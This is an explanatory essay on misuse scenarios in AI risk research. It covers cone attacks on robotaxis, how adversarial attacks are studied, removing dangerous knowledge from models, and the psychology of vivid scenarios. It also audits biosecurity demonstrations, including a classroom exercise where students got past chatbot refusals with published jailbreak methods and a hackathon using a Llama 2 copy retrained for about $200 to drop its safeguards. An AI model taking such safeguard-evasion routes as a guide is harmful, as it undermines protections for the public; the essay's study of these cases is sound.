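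People who want to stop self-driving cars have found a much easier method. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes a San Francisco group that disabled robotaxis in 2023 by placing cones on their bonnets. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (November 2026) covered a similar campaign in Denver. According to Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026), the cars treat cones as marking areas they must not enter. A better image classifier wouldn't help, because the cars already identify the cones correctly. These people wanted to stop the cars, not crash them, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about the attacker in the stop-sign scenario.

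### Whether researchers changed their methods

Research practice changed slowly after 2018. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave the cost of an attack in money, and none counted the attacker's time. Researchers usually measured effort by the number of tries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 tries and the third-placed team needed 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so an attacker with little time might prefer the third-placed team's method.

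Road-sign research had a similar gap. Wang and colleagues list six earlier studies, published from 2017 to 2024, that made sticker or poster attacks work in the physical world. Only two tested their attacks on a commercial car, and each used a single car model.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published attacks labelled "real-world". Academics had carried out some of them without malice, and others wouldn't have achieved a real attacker's goals. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), a paper on software that detects network intruders, repeated that there was no concrete evidence of intruders using gradients to avoid detection. It cited earlier work for this, so it adds little new evidence.

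A bigger change came when researchers began studying chatbots. Rando and colleagues report that researchers now almost always let the attacker type anything, and some also let the attacker retrain the model. This removes the artificial limit that Gilmer and colleagues criticised, mainly because the goal is different. There is no point in attacking an image classifier by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, whereas a chatbot should never give dangerous help, however someone words the request.

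The new rules make an attack's success harder to judge. People can easily check whether a classifier has called a cat a dog, but they have trouble judging whether a chatbot's bomb instructions would work. Schwinn and colleagues therefore want researchers to return to simpler problems, such as testing one type of harm at a time. Even if a paper allows every possible attack, it still has to explain why the person in its scenario would choose the one it studies.

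### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

The two tests also apply to removing dangerous knowledge from models, a method that researchers often motivate with weapons misuse. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but the models still have the knowledge, and users find jailbreaks, prompts that get past the safeguards. Rando and colleagues summarise the reasoning for removal: if a model doesn't know how to do something dangerous, such as designing a bioweapon, attacks "will never be successful".

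Suppose that a paper on this method opens with the novice who asks a chatbot for help making a pathogen. The novice has several options if the chatbot doesn't help:

| What the novice tries next | Would removing the knowledge stop it? |
|---|---|
| Rewording the request or using a jailbreak | Yes, if the knowledge is really gone and the model can't look it up |
| Retraining a downloaded copy of the model | Only if retraining can't easily restore the knowledge |
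| Giving the model scientific papers or access to the web | No, because the model can still explain and combine what it reads |
| Using another chatbot, a search engine or a textbook | No |
| Looking for materials and a laboratory | No |

The argument for the method is strongest in the first row, because a jailbreak can only extract knowledge that the model already has.

The second row is harder. Retraining takes skills that the novice probably lacks, although someone else could retrain a model and share the result. Rando and colleagues report that attackers can break many recently proposed defences by changing both the prompt and the model. It is also difficult to tell whether a model that fails a set of proxy questions about dangerous biology has lost the knowledge or merely stopped showing it. If a little retraining brings back far more than the new training material contained, the knowledge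 was probably still there.

The third and fourth rows are like knocking over the stop sign, since the novice avoids the defence without defeating it. Removing knowledge from one chatbot does little good if another gives the same help. The last row is about a part of the plan that the method was never meant to address.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can instead filter dangerous exchanges and give trusted biologists special access, whereas removing the knowledge takes it away from everyone who uses that model. The paper would have to explain why removal is better than these measures, or what it adds to them.

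The method fits a different scenario much better. Suppose a developer is about to let anyone download a model that can explain a step previous attackers failed to complete, and no other available model or public source explains it. After the release, the developer can't filter requests or recall the copies, so any protection has to be part of the model. Removing the knowledge would then block the attacker's easiest route, provided that retraining or other sources couldn't restore it.

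An author who used this scenario would have to show that the model knows something attackers can't easily learn elsewhere, and test the method against people who can retrain the model. An author who opens with a novice using a chatbot can easily overlook both requirements.

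## Experiments on how vivid scenarios affect judgments of probability

Critics of misuse scenarios often argue that a vivid story makes an event seem more likely than it is. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1970s, mostly with stories about elections, illnesses and wars. More recently, researchers have tested messages about AI, with less clear results.

### The conjunction fallacy

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent of the students chose the second answer.

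It can't be the right one, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two events A and B:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) ≥ P(A and B)

The last step holds because probabilities can't be negative. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. They thought people were judging how well each answer matched the description of Linda, a habit they called representativeness. Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the answer match her description better.

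Another of their experiments is closer to a misuse scenario. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone.

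An invasion would be a good reason to break off diplomatic relations, so a break would be fairly likely if an invasion happened. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people estimating the chance of both events start from that high probability and don't lower it enough to account for how unlikely the invasion is.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about Mr P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked several possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. The figure rose to 50% when the finding specified that he had killed the employee to stop them from talking to the police. Yet the version with the motive is less probable, since it excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. The researchers found that a motive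 has this effect when it is plausible but not the first one people would think of.

A writer can easily do the same with the novice and the chatbot by adding that the novice lost his job at a water company and wants revenge. These details make the story more convincing, but it then covers fewer of the people who might attack.

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios bias people towards expecting a plan to succeed. A writer can describe the one path to success step by step, but no story can include all the individually unlikely ways to fail, such as a broken machine, a suspicious supplier or a talkative friend. Risk models account for this by multiplying the chances of the separate steps.

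### Disputes about the conjunction fallacy

Misreading the question doesn't explain these results. Someone who sees "bank teller" beside "bank teller and feminist" may take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. But when Tversky and Kahneman spelled it out as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. For the Istanbul result, the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion".

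The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raised a different objection. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, describes a dispute in 1996 over his claim that many such biases disappear when people think about counts instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own paper had already provided evidence for part of this. They asked students about a health survey of men: how many had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack? Students made the error when they gave a higher answer to the second question. The wording made a great difference:

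| How the researchers asked | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, after estimating the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman explained this by saying that counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. Gigerenzer's side replied that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible", while a count has only one. On that view, many people interpreted the question reasonably, but not as the researchers intended.

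Ambiguous words can't be the whole explanation. In a dice game with no mention of probability, students won $25 if the sequence of colours they picked came up. One option was identical to another except for an extra roll, so it could never be the better bet, yet 65% of students chose it.

Knowing the subject didn't help doctors. An average of 91% made the error when they ranked the symptoms a patient might have. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on a version of the Linda problem that made the comparison obvious, but 36% still got it wrong.

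These experiments show that extra detail can push a judgment in the wrong direction, even among professional forecasters. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they designed their problems to produce errors. The figures don't estimate how many readers a misuse scenario in the introduction of a research paper would mislead.

### Imagining an outcome

Merely imagining an event may make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did.

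Earlier researchers had asked people to explain a hypothetical event and concluded that explaining it made it seem likely, because people invented causes for it. Carroll suggested more simply that the event seemed likely because having imagined it once made it easier to imagine again. People often judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic.

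If Carroll is right, a scenario that is hard to picture might have the opposite effect. Steven Sherman and colleagues found this in 1985 with an invented disease. People who tried to imagine catching it thought it more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, and less likely when they were vague. Readers can easily picture a novice typing questions into a chatbot, but not the months of laboratory work that would have to follow.

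### Listing the ways something could happen

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. For example, people usually judge "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" to be more likely than "death from an accident", though the two mean the same thing. Tversky and Koehler called listing the different forms an event could take "unpacking".

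Doctors also give a set of possibilities a higher total probability when more of them are named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of two named illnesses and of "none of the above". The other half got the same list with three more illnesses added. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave the three extra illnesses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although these covered the same possibilities.

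A list has this effect both because it reminds people of things they had forgotten and because it draws attention to whatever is on it. Memory was unlikely to matter in a second experiment, in which Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The patient could have only one of these outcomes, but the four average estimates added up to 164%.

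Unpacking can also change decisions. Medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned several more serious causes.

The effect has limits. When students estimated either the chance that the heart attack patient would survive his hospital stay or the chance that he would die there, the averages added up to 99%, because naming one of only two possibilities brings the other to mind. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that some pairs of estimates added up to more than 100% and others to less. In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates (1989) found that people often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone, as if they were averaging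 them. Adding a far-fetched item to a list of possible attacks might therefore lower a reader's estimate of the chance that any of them will happen.

The most relevant lesson for AI papers is that people give too much weight to the possibilities an author specifies. A paper that describes one attack in detail and covers the rest with the phrase "other harms" is likely to make that attack seem too probable compared with the rest.

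### Probability neglect and movie-plot threats

People may also ignore a probability they know. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect" in 2002. He argued that when an outcome provokes strong emotions, people think about how bad it would be and give little thought to the odds. In one experiment that supports his argument, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the typical answers were $1 and $18.

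This problem is separate from the conjunction fallacy and harder for authors to fix. Adding an honest probability estimate to a frightening scenario corrects readers who had misjudged the probability, but does little for those who aren't taking it into account.

In 2005 the security specialist Bruce Schneier complained that governments were spending money on defending against "movie-plot threats", such as terrorists spreading anthrax from crop dusters. He argued that each plot was possible, but that there were far too many to defend against and attackers could switch to another. He preferred spending on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whichever plot the attackers choose. His argument doesn't depend on anyone misjudging a probability, because guarding crop dusters could be a poor use of money even if officials knew exactly how likely that attack was.

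An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar point about well-known books on superintelligence. Their stories make the subject easy to talk about, the expert said, but that doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

### Dark Winter

In June 2001, former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, for an exercise called Dark Winter. They played the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack on the United States, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. The organisers, who included biodefence researchers at Johns Hopkins University, assumed that the attack infected 3,000 people at first and that each would infect ten more.

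That second assumption, that each case leads to ten new ones, largely determined the result. At that rate, 3,000 cases become 30,000, then 300,000, then 3 million. The players received a worst-case projection of that size, with a million deaths. If each person infected three others instead, the third round would produce 81,000 new cases.

Critics, including the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg, argued that ten was much too high for an average. Modellers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used three in a study published later in 2001. The organisers defended their figure by citing European outbreaks that had begun in similar conditions and the small share of Americans who were still immune. Both sides could find outbreaks to support their position, because smallpox had spread at very different rates in different places.

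The government later bought enough vaccine for the whole population. Dark Winter's contribution to that decision is hard to judge, since the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came within four months of the exercise. But the exercise shows a weakness of scenarios that does not appear in the laboratory experiments. The players could argue about quarantine and vaccine supplies, but the most important number was already fixed in the scenario.

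### Dangers that people fail to imagine

The same experiments also support the opposite worry, that people underestimate dangers they haven't pictured. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 listed a lack of imagination among the government's failures. Before the attacks, a story about hijackers flying airliners into skyscrapers would have sounded like fiction.

The two groups of forecasters in Istanbul gave inconsistent answers, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which group was further from the truth. The invasion story may have led its group to overestimate the risk, or the other group may not have thought of Poland and so made its estimate of 0.14% too low. Diplomatic relations continued through 1983, but one year's outcome isn't enough to tell whether an estimate below 1% was right.

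It is also unclear whether the longer list improved the Stanford doctors' judgment. It did if it reminded them of illnesses they had overlooked. The Tel Aviv experiment is more informative because the estimates can be compared with published figures for similar patients. Every group's estimate was too high, and specifying an outcome made the estimates worse. Nobody has comparable figures for novices using chatbots, so we can't check whether a scenario has made readers' estimates more or less accurate.

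Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way of estimating its probability. Redelmeier and colleagues suggested comparing possibilities at the same level of detail. For a misuse scenario, this would mean giving as much detail about how the novice's plan might fail as about how it might succeed.

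Some defenders of research on extreme risks think the critics are the ones making the mistake. *Big bang, low bar* criticizes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and press coverage that dismissed extinction from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk". Every unprecedented disaster is hypothetical until it happens, so calling a danger hypothetical doesn't distinguish serious dangers from silly ones.

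### Experiments with messages about AI

The largest test of AI messages addresses a different criticism, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

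The catastrophe headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Ratings of AI's capability to cause one rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. People in that experiment thought the present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

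The evidence on whether reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms was mixed but mostly reassuring. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. A large effect on individuals is therefore unlikely, at least just after they read headlines.

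Institutions may behave differently from individuals. A person can worry about two problems at once, but a funder with a fixed budget has to spend less on one to spend more on the other. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. It would also be difficult to show that catastrophe stories caused a shift in either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's release explains the surges in both AI investment and concern about extinction.

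Other research suggests that stories of extinction don't move the public very much. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. The researchers were looking for messages that would mobilise the public behind AI regulation, and a message that doesn't do this can still change how likely people think a disaster is.

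Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked 89 audience members the same questions before and after Soares spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move in jumps. The mean rose by about 6 percentage points, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. Estimates rose among 60% of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject and none of the 10 self-described experts.

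There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. They also heard arguments and objections for an hour, so the change may have had little to do with vividness.

The experiment closest to a misuse scenario is about a cyberattack on satellites. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. They randomly assigned 894 people to write such a story about the attack, read an expert's account of a similar attack, or use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

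Writing the personal story made the risk feel 0.38 standard deviations closer than reading the expert's account did, so the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 65% of the readers. Writers' support for spending on satellite security and similar policies was 0.54 standard deviations higher. In a parallel experiment on science funding, the personal story again made the issue feel closer but had a much smaller effect on policy views.

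The opening of a research paper is more like the expert's account, since every reader gets the same story. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of that account's own effect. Compared with unrelated writing, it made the attack feel about 0.5 standard deviations closer but raised policy support by only about 0.1. If research papers work the same way, an opening scenario may make a danger feel much more real without changing many readers' minds about what to do. People can also feel close to a risk without thinking it probable.

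### Researchers, reviewers and policymakers

Most of these experiments tested members of the public, but the readers of AI risk papers are mainly researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each to one of four readings. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. Another was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

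Their opinions barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the readings. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some experts seem to have resisted the style itself. Asked what was implausible or problematic about the reading, one answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

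A larger survey contains a hint that vividness affects experts' judgments outside their own field. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, who rated the severity of risks they knew well and then chose their top three concerns from all 24. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came 8th among the concerns but only 20th for severity. The researchers suggest that some risks may come to mind more easily for people who don't study them. Weapons and cyberattacks, the usual subjects of misuse scenarios, were the most common concern, chosen by 26.8% of the experts. But they were also near the top for severity, so this concern doesn't need a psychological explanation.

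Neither study measured how misuse scenarios affect reviewers' decisions to accept papers or officials' decisions about what to fund. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give reviewers the same paper with and without its opening scenario, then ask them how likely the attack is and how important the work seems.

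## Early demonstrations and how later papers cited them

Authors who want a misuse scenario to sound less hypothetical have often cited three demonstrations from 2022 and 2023 in which part of such a scenario seemed to come true. In one, a drug company's software listed thousands of molecules that it predicted to be poisonous. In the other two, volunteers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked chatbots how to obtain a dangerous virus. Nobody in these demonstrations made a weapon or compared people who had AI with people who didn't.

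### Forty thousand predicted molecules

In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss security conference asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that designs medicines with AI, to talk about how people might misuse such technology. Its researchers tried an experiment with their own software, which proposes new molecules. Normally, molecules score higher if another model predicts they will work against a disease, and lower if they are predicted to be toxic. The researchers reversed the scoring to favour toxicity, and the program listed 40,000 molecules in under six hours. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described the result as a thought experiment that had become "a computational proof".

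The computer produced a list of structures with predicted toxicities. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules or test them on cells or animals. Some may be less toxic than predicted, and some may be very hard to make. To harm people, someone would also have to produce enough of a toxic molecule and find a way to expose people to it. Urbina and colleagues acknowledged this gap when they warned that a bad actor could take what they had "vaguely described to the next logical step".

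Professionals ran the experiment using software they had built themselves, so it also has little to do with novices or chatbots. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they had already used the software to look for medicines that act on the same part of the body's chemistry as a known nerve agent.

In *A different shade of grey* (2022), a response to Urbina and colleagues' paper, the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay objected that the world already has enough chemical weapons. As with the stop-sign example, the question is whether a real attacker would choose this method. A cult or a lone attacker would probably do better with a substance whose effects are already known. Urbina and colleagues had a more suitable attacker in mind, such as a hostile state "looking for a technological edge", but later retellings rarely mention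 one.

Later accounts soon dropped the word "predicted" too. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) said that such algorithms can easily be inverted "to develop bioweapons", although the molecules were chemicals. Five months later, the introduction to *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), a podcast with two of the paper's authors, said the model could design "thousands of new biochemical weapons in a matter of hours". The paper's own summary also refers to the design of "biochemical weapons", so the journalists weren't solely to blame.

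Lentzos told Scientific American that the research could be a "useful springboard for policy development". Ekins, who runs the company, was still speaking on the subject in July 2024, at the US government seminar *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024). Urbina and colleagues asked how many of the hundreds of companies with similar software had even considered misuse. The experiment works well as a warning to their own industry, because it shows why companies should consider misuse without anyone having to synthesise a molecule.

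### An hour in a classroom

The second demonstration took place in an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future". Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. Each group had one computer for GPT-4 and several other chatbots, and members could use search engines on their own devices.

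At the end of the hour, the groups told the class what they had found and how hard it had been to get the chatbots to answer, and nothing else was measured. The chatbots had named possible pathogens and explained in general terms how scientists obtain them. Two groups met occasional refusals, which they got around with methods that other people had published online, and the third group met no refusals.

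Soice and colleagues conclude in the abstract that once scientists credibly identify agents capable of causing a pandemic, chatbots will make them "widely accessible", even to people with little laboratory experience. They are more cautious in the rest of the paper, writing that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". They attribute this mainly to how little is publicly known about which pathogens would cause one, and less to the chatbots' abilities. They also found that the chatbots had failed to mention a serious obstacle to making one of the viruses. In a methods section near the end, they describe the work as "a qualitative classroom exercise", without detailed records or repeated prompts.

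The students weren't typical members of the public. They had already heard experts lecture on biological risks, so they knew what sort of thing to ask about. They could also use search engines throughout, so it's unclear how much they would have found without the chatbots.

### A hackathon with a modified model

Later that year, two of the same researchers ran a more careful exercise with a larger team, reported in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access…?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model privately and retrain it.

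Seventeen people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, had one to three hours to pose as bioterrorists and ask two models how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. The researchers chose that virus because it would probably fail to spread today. One model was Meta's open model Llama 2, with its safeguards in place. The other, nicknamed "Spicy", was a version of Llama 2 that other developers had retrained to answer anything. Participants could also search the web.

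The researchers had privately written a checklist of the information someone would need, and they compared the chat logs with it. No participant obtained enough, though one came very close. Whenever participants missed something important, the researchers themselves asked Spicy and found it could supply the answer. They reported that the model could guide someone through the easiest route in 30 minutes "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses".

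A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* immediately objected to that condition, replying "What an 'if'!", because only someone who already knows the subject can tell which answers to ignore. Gopal and colleagues' findings support the critic, since invented facts and citations wasted a good deal of the participants' time.

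This exercise compared Llama 2, which had safeguards, with Spicy, a version without them. Llama 2 almost always refused openly malicious requests, while Spicy nearly always tried to help, and all but one of the participants found Spicy much more helpful. Removing the safeguards cost about $200, compared with millions to train the original model. These results are good evidence that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on its refusals. But all the participants had access to both models and the web, so the exercise couldn't show whether either model was more useful than the web alone.

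### What a demonstration can show

A single demonstration is enough to prove that something is possible. If a company maintains that its chatbot never gives dangerous advice, one dangerous answer refutes it, and no control group is necessary. Uplift is different because it is a comparison. A simple way to measure it is:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

A demonstration shows only how well people do with a chatbot, but uplift also depends on how well they would do without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of students can find a list of dangerous pathogens within an hour using a chatbot. The uplift is 50 percentage points if 10% can do it with a search engine, zero if 60% can, and negative if 70% can, meaning the chatbot made them worse at the task.

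The hackathon provides only a rough estimate of even the first term. No participant had a complete plan, but zero successes among 17 people are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%, at the 95% confidence level. That calculation also assumes that the 17 were a random sample of some larger group, but they came through the researchers' professional networks. The result therefore gives readers little reason to be reassured by the failure or alarmed by the near miss.

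| Demonstration | What it supports | What it can't support | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina and colleagues | Software for finding medicines can list molecules that a model predicts to be toxic. | The molecules would work as weapons, or attackers need AI to find one. | Laboratory tests, and chemists doing the same search without the program |
| Soice and colleagues | Chatbots in 2023 gave non-scientists information that safeguards should have withheld. | The students learned more than they would have from a search engine. | Similar groups with search engines only |
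| Gopal and colleagues | Cheap retraining removes an open model's refusals. | The retrained model helps people more than the web does. | Similar people with the web only |

Filling in the last column still wouldn't reveal how likely an attack is, because all the volunteers were pretending.

### Following the citations

In late 2023 the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn checked how policy researchers were using this kind of evidence. *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023) examines *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which argues that some future models will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk they could find in the paper.

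The audit applies two principles that bear on whether AI would make a difference. The first, substitution, requires evidence that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere. The second is that a lack of that information must be what stops people from making a weapon. 1a3orn compares this with atomic bombs, where the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

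One of the chains of citations runs as follows:

1. Seger and colleagues write that highly capable models could make it "easier for non-experts to access known biological weapons". They cite *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023).
2. Sandbrink's paper is an essay without experiments. It suggests that a chatbot might have helped some past weapons programmes that failed, but calls it "an open question" how much better chatbots are than search engines at teaching such subjects. It describes the risks as "still largely speculative". For one of its four arguments about chatbots, it relies on Soice and colleagues.
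3. Soice and colleagues base their paper on what three groups told their class after an hour with chatbots and search engines.

The chain of citations therefore ended in a set of classroom reports with nothing to compare them with. Each step was defensible on its own, since Seger and colleagues wrote "could" and Sandbrink plainly stated what was still unknown. But a reader who sees a numbered reference after a claim about weapons will probably expect that someone has tested the claim.

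In their recommendations, Seger and colleagues also cite the classroom exercise directly, alongside Sandbrink's essay, for the possibility that models could "materially assist" the development of weapons. The essay partly depends on the exercise, so the two sources are less independent than they look.

1a3orn found that other policy papers cite the exercise too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites it for the claim that chatbots can give "step-by-step instructions" for creating the deadliest known pathogens. What Soice and colleagues reported was weaker, because the chatbots directed students to instructions that scientists had already published, and the students "did not have time" to ask for help following them.

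Seger and colleagues also relied on evidence from outside the classroom, a statement from Anthropic, whose biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. The company concluded that models without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone, and that the effect was "likely small today" but growing. 1a3orn considered this the best of the evidence. The statement at least makes the right comparison, but Anthropic didn't publish the data, so outsiders couldn't tell what it meant by "small" or whether anyone had spent 150 hours trying the same tasks with a search engine.

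In the audit, 1a3orn also suggested that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder that had given money to most of the organisations involved, might have got the conclusions it wanted. This is the weakest part of the audit. One commenter, who worked for an organisation with the same funder, could recall it asking for something specific only once. Others pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded researchers who doubted that knowledge was the main obstacle to making biological weapons. In any case, the lack of a control group is just as serious whoever paid for the exercise.

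1a3orn also made a citation mistake. The audit treats the policy paper as representative partly because "lots of AI policy people" had praised it. A commenter noticed that all four people the audit linked to were co-authors of the paper. One of them replied that they had only said they were pleased to have contributed, but agreed that the criticism of the biological evidence was valid.

### The researchers' replies

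In a long reply to the audit, a co-author of the hackathon paper agreed that a group with only a search engine would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had discussed including one but decided against it. The co-author also conceded that a significant increase in risk from current open models "does not follow from the paper". On LessWrong, the forum where 1a3orn had posted the audit, a co-author using the name a g wrote that the paper "doesn't really answer" whether such models are worse than internet search.

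The team was mainly concerned about future models, which they expected to know more and make up less. After people had begun discussing the paper, the team revised it to make this clearer and added the word "future" to the title.

The audit had already objected that the experiment is irrelevant if the argument is about future models. Gopal and colleagues had defended their work by arguing that models make information easier to find and understand, which affects what people attempt. 1a3orn rewrote that passage with "Google search" in place of the models. The new version makes just as much sense, yet hardly anyone would conclude from it that governments should have banned search engines.

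The co-author partly accepted this, saying the team could have made much the same argument without the hackathon. Experts could have reported that a model was able to guide them and would probably help beginners too, but the team thought policymakers would find that less clear. On this account, the hackathon was partly a motivating example that gave readers a concrete case to think about, as a short story does, although it also looked like a measurement.

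The experiment is still relevant to future models because it showed how cheaply people can remove safeguards once they have the weights, which matters more as models become more capable. The hackathon couldn't show that future models will be capable enough to make a difference, so the argument relies on a forecast for that.

### Did the audit understate the risk?

Several commenters accepted the criticism of the studies but thought 1a3orn had made the danger sound too small. In the audit, 1a3orn mentions the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, and suggests that a cure for several cancers could be worth even a hundred such attacks. Commenters answered that the relevant comparison is a pandemic, which could kill millions. 1a3orn replied that papers on AI risk also use anthrax as an example. Sandbrink's essay does, but that doesn't answer the point about pandemics.

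Another objection was that biology is dual-use. Open models good enough to help cure cancer will probably also be good enough to help with weapons, so it is inconsistent to count on the benefits of future models while judging the risks by current ones. The hackathon's co-author challenged sceptics to bet that chatbots would have almost no effect on drug research within three to ten years. 1a3orn expected chatbots to speed up laboratory work as spreadsheets do, for both good and bad purposes, and thought this would be beneficial overall.

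A third group of comments concerned the substitution principle. Information can be public and still take so long to find and understand that most people give up. A tutor who answers questions at once may therefore help even if every answer is already in a library. This is a sound objection to treating "you can find it online" as conclusive. It is also a claim about how people behave, which a study with a control group would test directly.

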